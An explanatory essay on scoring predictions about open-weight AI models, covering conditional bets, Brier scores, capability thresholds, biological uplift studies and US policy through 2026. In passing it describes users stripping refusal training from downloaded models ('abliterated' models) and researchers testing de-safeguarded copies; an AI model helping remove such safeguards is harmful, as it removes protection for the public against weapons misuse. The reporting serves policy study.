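# Predictions about future open-weight AI models: why they are hard to score and how they could be tested

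## Open weights, conditional predictions and how forecasts are scored

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Since 2023, developers, governments and researchers have argued over whether to limit the release of such models once they can give real help with building biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. The argument is largely about models that nobody has built yet. People who want limits warn about future models above some level of ability, and people who oppose limits mostly reply that the danger has not arrived. Both kinds of claim are hard to score as right or wrong.

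### What releasing the weights does

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. When a user types a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights contain what the model has learned and are stored in one file. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, but running it requires owning or renting a server full of expensive chips.

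The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on its own machines and lets users send requests over the internet, so it can read those requests, block some of them and ban users. When Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

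Users of an open-weight model have the file containing its weights. (An open-source model, strictly speaking, also comes with its training data and code.) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, covers the benefits and risks. Users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and pay only for computing, and no provider can change or withdraw their copy. Some safety research also needs the weights. But release removes most of the developer's means of control, because monitoring, filters and bans depend on requests passing through the developer's servers, and they no longer do. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can often reverse it with little effort. CBS News counted more than 8,000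 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, under the search term "abliterated", which means that somebody has altered the model so that it stops refusing.

Releasing a model's weights is permanent because the developer cannot change or delete the copies other people have downloaded. A developer who finds a problem in a closed model can patch it or switch it off. After an open release, the developer can publish a better version, but nothing obliges people to update or to stop sharing the old one.

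### What each side claims

"Restriction side" and "openness side" are shorthand, since views vary within each camp. The restriction side would limit release above some threshold of capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a current version of its argument in a July 2026 post for Anthropic. He wrote that powerful models may help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that open weights may raise that risk because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw the weights. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He does not want a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Much of his case rests on a guess that attackers might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while defenders would need years to respond.

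Supporters of open weights would allow release until someone shows harm. The broadest recent statement of this position is the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published by Microsoft and signed by companies including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the companies wrote it after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to US frontier performance at a fraction of the cost and the US government began to consider action. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', that flaws are found sooner when many outsiders can examine a model, and that closed models can also fail or be breached where outsiders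 cannot see it. Amodei disagrees and thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more than defenders. Neither side has a measurement that settles the question.

A worry about power underlies the technical argument. If only closed models are lawful above a threshold, a handful of firms decide who may use the strongest systems and on what terms, and the government that licenses those firms gains power over everyone else. The signatories warn of critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restriction is itself the greater danger, including the state's ability to interfere with access to information. Some critics also see a commercial motive. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute,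 which campaigns against monopoly, says that many of the safety views are sincere but that the leading closed labs are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Amodei replied in Fortune (2026) that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway because of the computing it needs, and that open models only partly help, since somebody still has to pay for the computers that train and run them. That seems right, but it does not address the worry that licensing would give the government too much power.

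### De Finetti's called-off bet

"If a developer releases the weights of a model above a certain capability, somebody will use it to cause mass casualties" is a conditional prediction, meaning that it covers only what happens if its condition is met. How should a scorekeeper score it in a year when nobody releases such a model?

In a typescript dated September 1928, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti concluded that a conditional bet has three possible results. The bettor wins if the condition and the outcome both occur, and loses if the condition occurs without the outcome. If the condition fails, the bet is off and the stakes are returned. For example, a man might bet that a coin will show heads if he throws it, and then not throw it. Elementary logic counts his statement as true, because it treats any "if" statement with a false condition as true, but nobody would pay him. Baratgin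 (2021) translated and discussed the typescript in *Discovering Early de Finetti’s Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*. In lectures at Trieste a few years later, de Finetti used the example of a football match, where the bettors can agree that a draw makes the bet void.

| Model above the threshold released? | Mass-casualty use follows? | "If" in elementary logic | De Finetti's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
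| Yes | Yes | True | Won |
| Yes | No | False | Lost |
| No | Yes, by some other means | True | Void |
| No | No | True | Void |

The two right-hand columns differ in the bottom two rows, which causes much confusion. Someone who warns of future models can correctly say that events have never refuted the warning, but in the void rows events could not have refuted it. For the same reason, an opponent is wrong to cite those quiet years as a refutation.

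The bet also fixes what the probability in a conditional forecast means. Let a ticket cost p, pay 1 if the condition C and the harm H both occur, and refund p if C fails. At a fair price the cost equals the expected payment:

p = P(C and H) + p × (1 − P(C)), and so p = P(C and H) / P(C)

De Finetti derived the same formula more strictly, by showing that if someone's betting prices break it, an opponent can combine bets to win whatever happens. If the chance of release is 50% and the chance of release followed by harm is 10%, then p is 20%. But p is also 20% if those figures are 5% and 1%, so you can't tell from a conditional forecast how likely its condition is. "Such models will be dangerous" and "such models are not here yet" can both be true, and people who make these two claims are often not contradicting each other.

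### The Brier and logarithmic scores

When the condition does come about, or when there was none, a scoring rule grades the forecast. Let p be the probability the forecaster gave, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a yes-or-no question the two usual rules are:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower is better on both. A forecaster who said 20% gets these marks:

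| Forecast of 20% | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.61 |
| The event does not happen | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.22 |

For comparison, someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the Brier score and about 0.69 on the logarithmic score, whatever happens.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by announcing the probability she believes, so she cannot expect to gain by exaggerating a risk or playing it down. If she believes the chance is q but announces p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = q. The same calculation gives the same result for the logarithmic score. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize false certainty. A forecast of 0% for something that then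 happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score.

A conditional forecast whose condition is never met must be left out of the forecaster's average. Zero is a perfect Brier score, so recording such a forecast as zero rewards a prediction that nobody tested. A single result is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. She gets a poor score when an event she gave a 20% chance happens, but if her forecasts are good, one in five of those events should happen. Judging her takes dozens of settled questions, and very few questions in the dispute over open weights have been settled.

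### Three kinds of threshold

Most conditions in this debate take the form "a model above threshold X", and people measure X in three quite different ways.

Computing power is the simplest measure. A regulator counts the arithmetic operations used in training and applies the rule above a set number. Amodei has proposed mandatory third-party testing for models above "a threshold of compute", in a passage that readers quoted in the Hacker News thread on *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A developer knows the figure before training ends, and there is little to argue over. But computing power tracks ability only loosely. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran into the same difficulty with model size. Its 2024 study, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters,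 and NTIA staff admitted that better designs could let models below the line match older ones above it. Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, loosens the link further because the new model needs much less computing to reach a given ability.

A test score measures ability directly. AISI, for example, records how often a model completes 70 cybersecurity tasks graded from technical non-expert to expert. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper describes capability thresholds as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. A threshold can depend on how other models perform. Inc. Russia reported that a policy the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December 2026 applies its strictest treatment to a model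 that equals or beats the leading closed models in any one dangerous area. As those closed models improve, a model in the strictest tier this year could fall into the loosest a few years later without any change to its weights.

Measured uplift comes closest to what people fear. Researchers give one group the model and another group only the tools they already had, set both the same task, and compare success rates. Suppose 15% of the group with the model succeed and 5% of the other group do. Uplift is then ten percentage points, or a factor of three, so a threshold has to specify which measure it uses. These trials are slow and expensive, and the result depends on which tools the comparison group may use. Marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond existing tools, depends on the same choice of baseline.

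Uplift does not always lead to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI practice with older industries, which set limits based on how likely and how severe an accident would be. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk. This accounts for the possibility of harm but tends to leave out who might attack and what stands in their way. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold without causing harm, so a developer's rule can work as written even when the prediction of harm behind it is wrong.

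### Five reasons why a prediction resists scoring

1. The condition is not yet met. Amodei's fear that "sufficiently capable" models will help people weaponise pandemic viruses cannot fail until such a model exists. The openness side has the same problem, since its warning about concentrated power depends on restrictions: in November 2026 US officials were weighing a rule to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had stopped short of restricting the Chinese developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

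2. The threshold is vague. "Sufficiently capable" is again the example, because it names no test and no score. Companies' formal commitments often do no better. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reviewers graded twelve developers' safety frameworks, gave the median one about 18%, and found the wording too loose to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The industry letter has its own soft spot: its signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and do not specify how much harm, or who must demonstrate it.

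3. There is no date. NTIA's staff expected open models to match the abilities of leading closed ones "within months or years", a forecast that no calendar can embarrass.

4. The outcome is too rare. Take a pandemic started with a model's help, and two forecasters who put its yearly chance at 1% and at 0.1%. After a quiet year their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, both close to perfect, although one of them thinks the danger ten times greater. If the attack happens the scores are 0.98 and 0.998, which hardly separates them either. (The logarithmic score does a little better here, with 4.6 against 6.9.) How far a run of quiet years should move opinion is a separate piece of arithmetic.

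5. Action taken on the warning changes the outcome. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for overseas data centres that sell Chinese companies large amounts of advanced computing power, and the next Chinese flagship models, which might have tested predictions about open weights, are now in doubt.

The chip rule shows how complicated this last reason can get. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed people who say that Z.AI, a Chinese developer, missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because US companies had become better at blocking distillation, and that the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Chinese developers are not all equally exposed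 to the rule. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA for *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do.

Suppose someone forecast in July 2026 that an open-weight model would equal that month's best closed models within a year, and by July 2027 none has. The forecaster may have misjudged the technology, or government rules may have prevented such a model. Washington's motives don't help us tell which, because rivalry with China drives its chip rules at least as much as fear of misuse does. Amodei, however, supports chip controls partly because they would indirectly slow the models he worries about. A forecaster can add "unless governments act" to her prediction, but it then becomes a bet that is called off, and can't be scored, if they do act.

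## The 2023 warning that AI would help make biological weapons within two to three years

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI systems might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Few predictions in the dispute over open weights come with a date. This one does, and its deadline has passed, since the two years ended in July 2025 and the three years in July 2026. Summaries of the warning usually leave out Amodei's qualifications, which determine how it should be scored.

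### What Amodei said

Amodei submitted a text beforehand, the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023). Some steps in using biology to cause harm, he wrote, need specialised knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI models could supply it. The models of the day could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He then projected forward:

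| Part of the prediction | Amodei's words |
|---|---|
| Date | the systems "we expect to see in 2-3 years" |
| Strength | "a substantial risk" |
| Outcome | AI systems "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces" |
| Condition | "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" |
| Consequence | this "could greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical capability for a large-scale attack |

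In this passage Amodei predicts a capability, not an attack. He gives no probability, and adds that more people could then have the technical means for an attack. The condition about guardrails is slightly odd, because guardrails change what a model will tell its users, not what it has learned. The sensible reading is that people could get everything they lacked from an unguarded system.

He was less careful when speaking. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), his opening statement leaves out the condition about guardrails when he describes systems "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He later called the biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is much stronger than "a substantial risk". Asked what Congress should do, he said he would "really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024".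 The written version is fairer to score because he had time to choose the words.

The two-to-three-year estimate also applies to the most capable models, which were closed in 2023. Amodei said in his testimony only that bad actors could repurpose open models "if powerful enough open-source models become available". When Senator Richard Blumenthal raised the subject, Amodei answered that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", but that he was worried about where they were heading. He gave no year by which an open model would be dangerous.

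Amodei based the figure of two to three years on a trend in computing. He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it (growing two to five times a year), their speed (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of the algorithms (roughly doubling every year). At his slowest rates, power grows about 5.7-fold a year, or 32-fold over two years. At his fastest, it grows 20-fold a year, or 8,000-fold over three. He did not say how large an increase would turn unreliable help into complete help. That part of the forecast relied on the judgement of Anthropic and its advisers, who had seen results that the public had not. Amodei offered senators a private briefing.

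### The same claim about open weights

Two papers from later in 2023 applied this reasoning to the release of weights. In the first, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) brought together 17 people in the Boston area, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants played bioterrorists who openly stated their intentions and asked two AI models for help obtaining a historical pandemic virus. The researchers picked a virus to which most people now have some immunity. One model was Meta's Llama 2, then the largest open-weight language model, and the other was a copy that somebody had altered so that it stopped refusing.

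The unaltered model almost always refused, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer. None of the participants gathered enough information in the one to three hours they had, though one came very close. Participants lost a lot of time to wrong answers and invented references.

The event tested safeguards quite well, but it could not test the capability of future models. Gopal and colleagues treated the refusals of the unaltered Llama 2 as a stand-in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and assumed that later models would give fuller and more accurate answers. Despite relying on this assumption, they made an unqualified prediction. They wrote that current models had arguably not crossed the threshold at which open release does more harm than good, but that "Future models will." They gave no date for this prediction and no way to test it.

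They also proposed making developers who release weights liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set size and requiring them to insure against it. The premiums would have helped people score predictions, because premiums reflect insurers' estimates of the risk, and insurers lose money when those estimates are wrong.

In the second paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued more cautiously that for some models likely to appear in the near future, the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits, "at least initially". Publishing the source code of ordinary software tends to help defenders find and fix flaws. Seger and colleagues expected this to work less well for AI models, because their flaws are slow to study and hard to fix, and malicious users have no reason to install the repaired version.

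The paper uses other researchers' definition of the harm it warns about, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is much vaguer about the capability that would cause this harm. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that performs a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a human or better, and acknowledges that it is hard to know when a model has crossed the critical threshold. For timing, it cites Anthropic, which had said that the effects were probably small at the time and could arrive in "the next two to three years, rather than five or more". The paper therefore adds no independent support for Amodei's date.

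### The critics and the reply

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models, and concluded that none gave good evidence for a ban. The best were statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The others led back to a single experiment without a control group.

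The Llama 2 event also had no control group doing the same task with only a search engine, so nobody can say how much the models helped. Members of Gopal's team accepted this in online replies and agreed that their paper did not show that current open models raised the risk from non-experts. They said their main claim was about later models, which would know more and make up less. One of them hoped for a controlled study like the one RAND, a US research institute, was then running, and pointed readers to a place where they could bet on the result.

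Another reader, commenting on *Propaganda or Science*, took a position between the two. The reader thought that current models did not seem to help terrorists much and that the existing papers lacked the controls to show whether they did, but that 1a3orn had understated the case for risk.

The team's reply is logically sound, because a finding about Llama 2 can't refute a claim about its successors. But the finding can't do much to support that claim either, so the claim rested on the trend in capability and on Anthropic's private results. 1a3orn was right that anyone who distrusted both had no public evidence to go on.

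### The controlled studies of early 2024

In January 2024, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in which teams of three played the attackers. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, each of the 15 teams had to plan one of four biological scenarios. They had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Every team could use the internet, and for each scenario one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot.

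Experts then scored the plans for viability. According to the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, every plan scored somewhere between "untenable and problematic". Teams with one chatbot did slightly worse than teams with only the internet, and teams with the other chatbot did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND concluded that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

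OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on 31 January 2024. The study had 100 participants, 50 of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. The researchers randomly gave half of each group the internet only and the other half the internet plus GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and marked their answers out of ten. With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness, and the students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. The experts gained more than the students, which doesn't fit well with the worry that AI would help amateurs. The paper calls the gains "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

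Someone shared the result on a forum under the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, but neither study was large enough to show that there was no effect. By the usual rule of thumb, a trial with n subjects in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. With OpenAI's 25 or so people per group, that is 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. With four RAND teams for each chatbot, one per scenario, it is about two standard deviations, a very large effect. Both studies would probably have missed moderate help from a chatbot.

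Walsh raised a different objection, that RAND had told the public that language models do not raise the risk of a biological attack by non-state groups when it had measured only the quality of written plans. RAND's teams also used public chatbots with guardrails, which sometimes refused requests, while Amodei's prediction was about systems without adequate guardrails. OpenAI came closer to that condition by supplying a research version of GPT-4 that refused less.

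Neither study tested the prediction. The studies came out about eighteen months before the two-to-three-year window in Amodei's written testimony opened, and their findings roughly matched what he had told the Senate about the models of 2023. DailyAI quoted Christopher Mouton of RAND as saying that the result for the models of the time "doesn't preclude the possibility that they may be able to in the future".

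### What developers and RAND found by July 2026

Anthropic published a rating scale in September 2023 that can be used to track the company's own view over time. Level 2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what a search engine provides. Level 3 covers models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools that are not language models. In 2023 Anthropic rated the leading models at Level 2.

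In March 2025 Anthropic still reported only mild gains for novices, and even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In May 2025, two months before the start of the period Amodei had predicted, it released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold, as it had for earlier models, but had not established that it did. That July, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive proof that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

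These decisions were about how to handle uncertainty, and the companies made them using thresholds they wrote and tests they ran. Anthropic's chief executive had also made the forecast. But the label brings extra safeguards that cost money and annoy legitimate users, and two competitors applied it within two months of each other.

Later tests found larger effects. Biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology exercise as similar biologists with only the internet. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a 2026 trial with 33 participants in which biologists with a model earned 64% of the available marks on a planning task and those without one earned 37%, but graders found no plan fully viable. Leading models had by then outscored expert virologists on a written test of laboratory problems, but a randomised trial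 in 2025 found no significant overall gain when novices used models for hands-on laboratory work.

All of this concerns closed models, or models used by people the developer chose. The main evidence on open-weight models is a 2026 RAND study. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in a RAND interview that her team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team could also remove the safeguards easily and cheaply, and she thinks many capable actors could do the same.

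Guerra said that getting information out of a model is one small step, and that an attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Nobody has a good way to test whether a model helps across the whole process, so researchers rely on what she called snapshots.

Reported misuse provides even less evidence. As of July 2026, no large-scale biological attack carried out with a model's help was publicly known. The Claude accounts that Anthropic banned suggest that some people may be trying, but no developer would have seen their requests if they had used a downloaded model.

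### Marking the prediction clause by clause

| Clause | Mark in July 2026 | Why the mark is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI can fill in "all the missing pieces" | Partly right. Help to biologists on paper is large, and their plans still have gaps | The threshold is vague |
| Access: many more people have the technical means | Void for guarded closed models, undecided for open-weight ones | The condition is unmet for closed models, partly because developers acted on the warning. For open-weight models the threshold is vague |
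| Attacks: somebody uses the capability on a large scale | No known case, and no written prediction of one | The outcome is too rare, and precautions change it |
| The 2023 papers: future models will be too dangerous to release | Cannot be marked | There is no date, and the threshold is vague |

Amodei deserves credit for the direction of his prediction and, roughly, for its timing. Soon after his 2023 testimony, the best public studies found little or no help from AI. By the start of his two-to-three-year window, two leading developers could not rule out serious help, and by its end one had measured a large effect among trained biologists. But he warned of "a substantial risk" that AI could fill in "all the missing pieces", which is a demanding standard, and no public test shows a model meeting it. If "a substantial risk" meant 30%, his Brier score would be 0.09 if the outcome didn't happen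 and 0.49 if it did. Because the testimony gives no probability, it supports both a critic who calls the prediction a miss and a supporter who says he only gave it a modest chance.

The level of skill a model needs to fulfil the prediction may also change. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects people to bring biological questions to AI agents, which will run specialised design tools for them. Most of those tools are open-source and have no guardrails. A model that falls short alone might fill the gaps by using these tools, and "AI systems" in the testimony could mean either the model alone or the model with its tools.

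The access clause applies only if guardrails are missing, and that condition differs between open and closed models. Developers of the leading closed models did put guardrails in place, so for those models the bet is void in de Finetti's sense, and their safe record should not count against Amodei. His condition does hold for open-weight models, at least as far as refusals go, because users can remove the refusals. (His word "mitigations" could also cover defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Guerra recommends.) Since RAND puts open-weight models close to the frontier, the situation he described had largely arrived by 2026. Nobody has measured whether the range of capable attackers has widened. In a 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with a model were about four times as accurate on biology tests as novices without one. However, a good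 test score does not give someone the means to carry out an attack, and the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial made no significant overall gain.

The lack of recorded attacks is very weak evidence either way. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* forecasts that open release would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average once models can significantly help amateurs. Nearly all of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the forecast counts as 30 million deaths. If every pandemic were exactly that size, the added chance would be about one in 300 a year, though the essay puts it at somewhat more than one in 1,000. Even at one in 300, someone who fully believed the forecast would expect no such pandemic in 299 years out of 300.

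The warnings from Gopal's and Seger's teams are harder to score than Amodei's. A catastrophe could prove them right, but no number of safe releases would prove them wrong, because the next model could always be the dangerous one. The open-weight models that RAND tested in 2026 are far more capable than Llama 2. They may be the future models the two papers warned about, or they may fall one generation short, and neither paper includes a test for deciding which is true.

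## The US government's 2024 finding that evidence did not yet justify restrictions

In July 2024 a US agency published the government's first response to the 2023 warnings about open-weight models. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models or to rule out future restrictions.

In an executive order on AI signed on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with downloadable weights and to report on their risks, their benefits and the policy choices. The work went to NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises presidents on telecommunications, which received 332 written comments and held two public events. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, said that there had been "a strong narrative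 about risk" a year earlier and that the study took "a more balanced view" (O'Brien 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*).

### Three conditions and three options

NTIA considered only marginal risk. To count, a risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed models, exceed the risk from other technology such as search engines and smaller AI models, and come from future models, beyond what already released models make possible.

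The condition about future models makes sense because a restriction can only affect later releases. But it also makes evidence very hard to find, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. NTIA acknowledged that evidence for restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its release.

The agency then compared three policies:

| Policy | What it could involve | Main argument for | Main argument against |
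|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict release | Bans on publishing weights, export controls, licences, release in stages | Keeps dangerous tools from attackers and rival states | Slows safety research, drives investment abroad, and has no effect on models from countries without restrictions |
| Monitor | Regular testing, and staff able to respond | Gives the government time to build expertise and write narrower rules | Costs money, burdens companies and may expose their secrets |
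| Accept or promote openness | No new rules, or subsidies and government purchasing | Puts the least burden on developers and helps researchers | Leaves the government less able to understand risks or prepare for them |

Restrictions might also fail in court. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software.

NTIA judged the evidence "not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to monitor the risks and not to restrict weights for the time being. News coverage fairly described different parts of this. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* called the study "ultimately inconclusive", while O'Brien wrote that officials saw no need for restrictions right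 now.

### The monitoring plan

The plan, in the chapter published online as NTIA's *Recommendations*, has three steps.

1. Collect evidence. The government would standardise tests and audits of AI models and, where it had the legal power, require them. It would look hardest at closed models that outperform the best open ones, since open models tend to gain the same abilities later. It would decide which models need testing before their developers release the weights, and publish the results where possible. For each risk, even an unlikely one, officials would keep a file containing early-warning indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses.

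2. Evaluate it. Officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the lag between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions work best during that time.

3. Act on it. If an indicator reached its threshold, and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government would consider stepping in. At the extreme it could ban all public access to a model, even through the developer's own service. A milder rule would allow access through the service and forbid publishing the weights. Officials could also leave the model alone and restrict the physical materials an attacker needs.

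NTIA's staff added that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Much of the plan was about hiring and training people to do that work.

The indicators NTIA suggested are sensible, but none has a number attached that would trigger action:

| Indicator | What officials would watch | Threshold for action |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | Time between closed and open-weight models reaching the same ability | None |
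| Size | Number of parameters | None. The "tens of billions" in Biden's order only defined which models the study covered |
| Training computation | Arithmetic operations used in training | None. NTIA saw it as a first filter |
| Tested ability | Results on particular tasks | None |
| Adoption | How many people and organisations use the model | None |
| Outside conditions | For example, how easily people can get materials for a weapon | None, though an appendix has a sample scale |

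NTIA had a good reason to distrust limits on size, since Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. But a threshold can be measurable without depending on size, as the appendix shows. For the risk that a model helps somebody build a weapon, it lists possible responses for each combination of how much training that person would need and how easily they could get the materials. The table below shows where those responses include restricting access to weights.

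| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, light rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, heavy rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

NTIA offered this grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to experts in each field, but it is the closest the study comes to a testable rule. Under the grid, the gains that biologists with doctorates later made with Claude Opus 4.5 would not have been grounds for considering restrictions, however large they were. A model that let people with a master's degree build a weapon would have been, unless the law already tightly controlled the materials.

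### What happened after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) notes. NTIA's recommendations were not binding, so they did not need to be repealed.

The new administration combined two of NTIA's three policies. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) encouraged open-weight AI. Under the plan, NTIA would bring people together to spread the use of open models among small and medium-sized businesses, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, would handle testing. The tests may cover biosecurity, weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the use of foreign AI in the United States, among other subjects, according to the law firm Steptoe. The White House also wanted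 CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which NTIA's plan did not include.

CAISI has done a good part of the evidence-gathering. It still has voluntary agreements to test major developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, a process that began under Biden, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It has also tested a series of Chinese open-weight models. The first tests, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

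Those tests now give the lag a number. CAISI uses a method from school examinations that puts models and questions on one scale. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, then:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the abilities that best fit the results of many models on many questions, then compares a Chinese model with US models released earlier. Using this method, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier. The gap was only about two months on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that are not public. Still, because the two figures differ, a threshold stated in months would also have to name the tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had roughly the overall ability of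 a US model released six months earlier.

The event closest to NTIA's plan came that same month, when Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested Kimi K3 while its weights were still unreleased. They published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defenders. The two institutes did not specify what result would have been too dangerous, or what either government would do about it.

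On 2 June 2026 Trump gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers can then choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported. The order creates no licensing requirement, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In August, US companies' open-weight models were reportedly exempt from the new review, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026). The threshold would therefore be secret and would not apply to the open-weight models that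 Washington could most easily regulate.

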